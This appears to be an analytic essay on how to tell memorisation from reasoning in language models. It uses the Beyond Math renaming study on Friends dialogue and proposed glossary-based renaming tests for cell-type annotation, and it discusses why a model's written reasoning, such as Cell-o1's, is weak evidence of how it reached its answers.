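*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) gave models dialogue from television series such as *Friends*, with codes in place of the speakers' names, and asked them to name everyone in the scene. This is a joint task, since working out that one speaker is Monica leaves fewer names for the others. GPT-4o got 78.2 per cent right with the original names. It got 32.0 per cent when the characters were renamed, with Monica becoming Bojing and Joey becoming Cuixia, for example. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 lost about 30 points each. The models lost between 3 and 17 points on five other tasks, such as answering questions about a scene or inferring a character's personality.

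Jiang and Ferraro take the large drop as evidence that models recall the script word for word. But someone who has never memorised a line of *Friends* may know that Chandler is the sarcastic one, and renaming also makes that knowledge useless. The researchers therefore added a short description of each character under the new name. The descriptions made little difference, perhaps because a few general adjectives convey much less than knowledge of the series. The published list of replacements also gives some characters a name of the opposite gender, which could mislead a model that knows Chinese names.

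Three people checked whether renaming had made the questions unanswerable, and none marked any question as unsolvable. The scores of the two who had never seen the series changed by +0.9 and −2.7 points, while the score of the one who knew it fell by 7.2. This fits the idea that renaming removes an advantage of familiarity, but three people are too few to estimate its size.

### What renaming could show about cells

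Replacing the names in a cell puzzle with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", with no labelled examples or descriptions, would reduce accuracy to chance, one in N, because nothing would connect a name to a cell. Replacing the gene names with codes would have the same effect. A model that reasons perfectly would do no better than one that only retrieves, so the drop would show only that the task requires stored associations.

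Renaming is useful if the prompt supplies the knowledge that the new names remove. Researchers could give every gene and cell type an invented name and add a glossary, with entries such as "a dax has high levels of G17 and G42". The model would then have nothing about cells to recall. If it still did much better on cells in a batch than on cells one at a time, recall could not explain the difference.

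A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because the glossary might make single cells so easy that adding companions would help little. Researchers could remove glossary entries until the model again got 47 per cent of single cells right, then measure the gap. *SynthWorlds* similarly pairs documents about the real world with documents about an invented one that has the same structure, so that what a model already knows helps only with the first.

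A test of induction would need labelled examples. The model could study several batches with invented names and correct labels, write down what distinguishes a dax, and then label new cells in a fresh prompt using only this description. Smaller models may struggle with this. When O'Brien and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight of their rules and tested it on the ninth, it usually improved very little or got worse. The clear exception was the simplest rule, which only changes the sign of the result.

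### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A model's written explanation doesn't show whether the model needed to compare cells to reach its answer. In one published batch, Cell-o1 compares cell 10 with cell 8 before labelling cell 10 a memory B cell, but it might have given the same label without writing the comparison. The direct-answer Llama, for example, labels most cells correctly without writing any reasoning.

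Cell-o1's training gives a further reason for caution. Fang and colleagues had o1 write eight answers to each of 10,155 batches, and kept 3,912 examples in which the format and every label were right. They did not require the reasoning to be sound, so Cell-o1 learned to write the kind of text that preceded correct answers, including any that was irrelevant or wrong. Experts later classified the mistakes of Cell-o1 and other models, and one of their categories was correct reasoning followed by a contradictory label, such as listing the markers of a helper T cell and then answering "B cell".

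O'Brien and colleagues had another model turn the written explanations of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 72B into small programs, which gave the same answers as the models in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. This match doesn't show that the explanations caused the answers, because a model could guess an answer first and then write a rule that fits it. Checking the reasoning is also difficult. Khouja and colleagues asked language models to find the faulty steps in solutions to their puzzles, and the models missed errors and marked correct steps as faulty.

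Telling a model how to reason does not reliably separate memorisation from inference. Jiang and Ferraro instructed models to name speakers purely from memory, and GPT-4o did about as well as it did without the instruction. They conclude that it normally relies on memory, but it may equally have ignored the instruction and used the same method both times.

A better test would be to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers could stop an open model after it labels a cell "plasma cell", replace that label with "memory B cell", and let the model continue. If it then labels another cell "plasma cell", its later labels depend on what it has written, as they would if it were working by elimination. If its later labels stay the same, the written elimination probably did not produce the answer. Researchers outside OpenAI can't run this test on o1, because users can't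 see or edit most of its reasoning.
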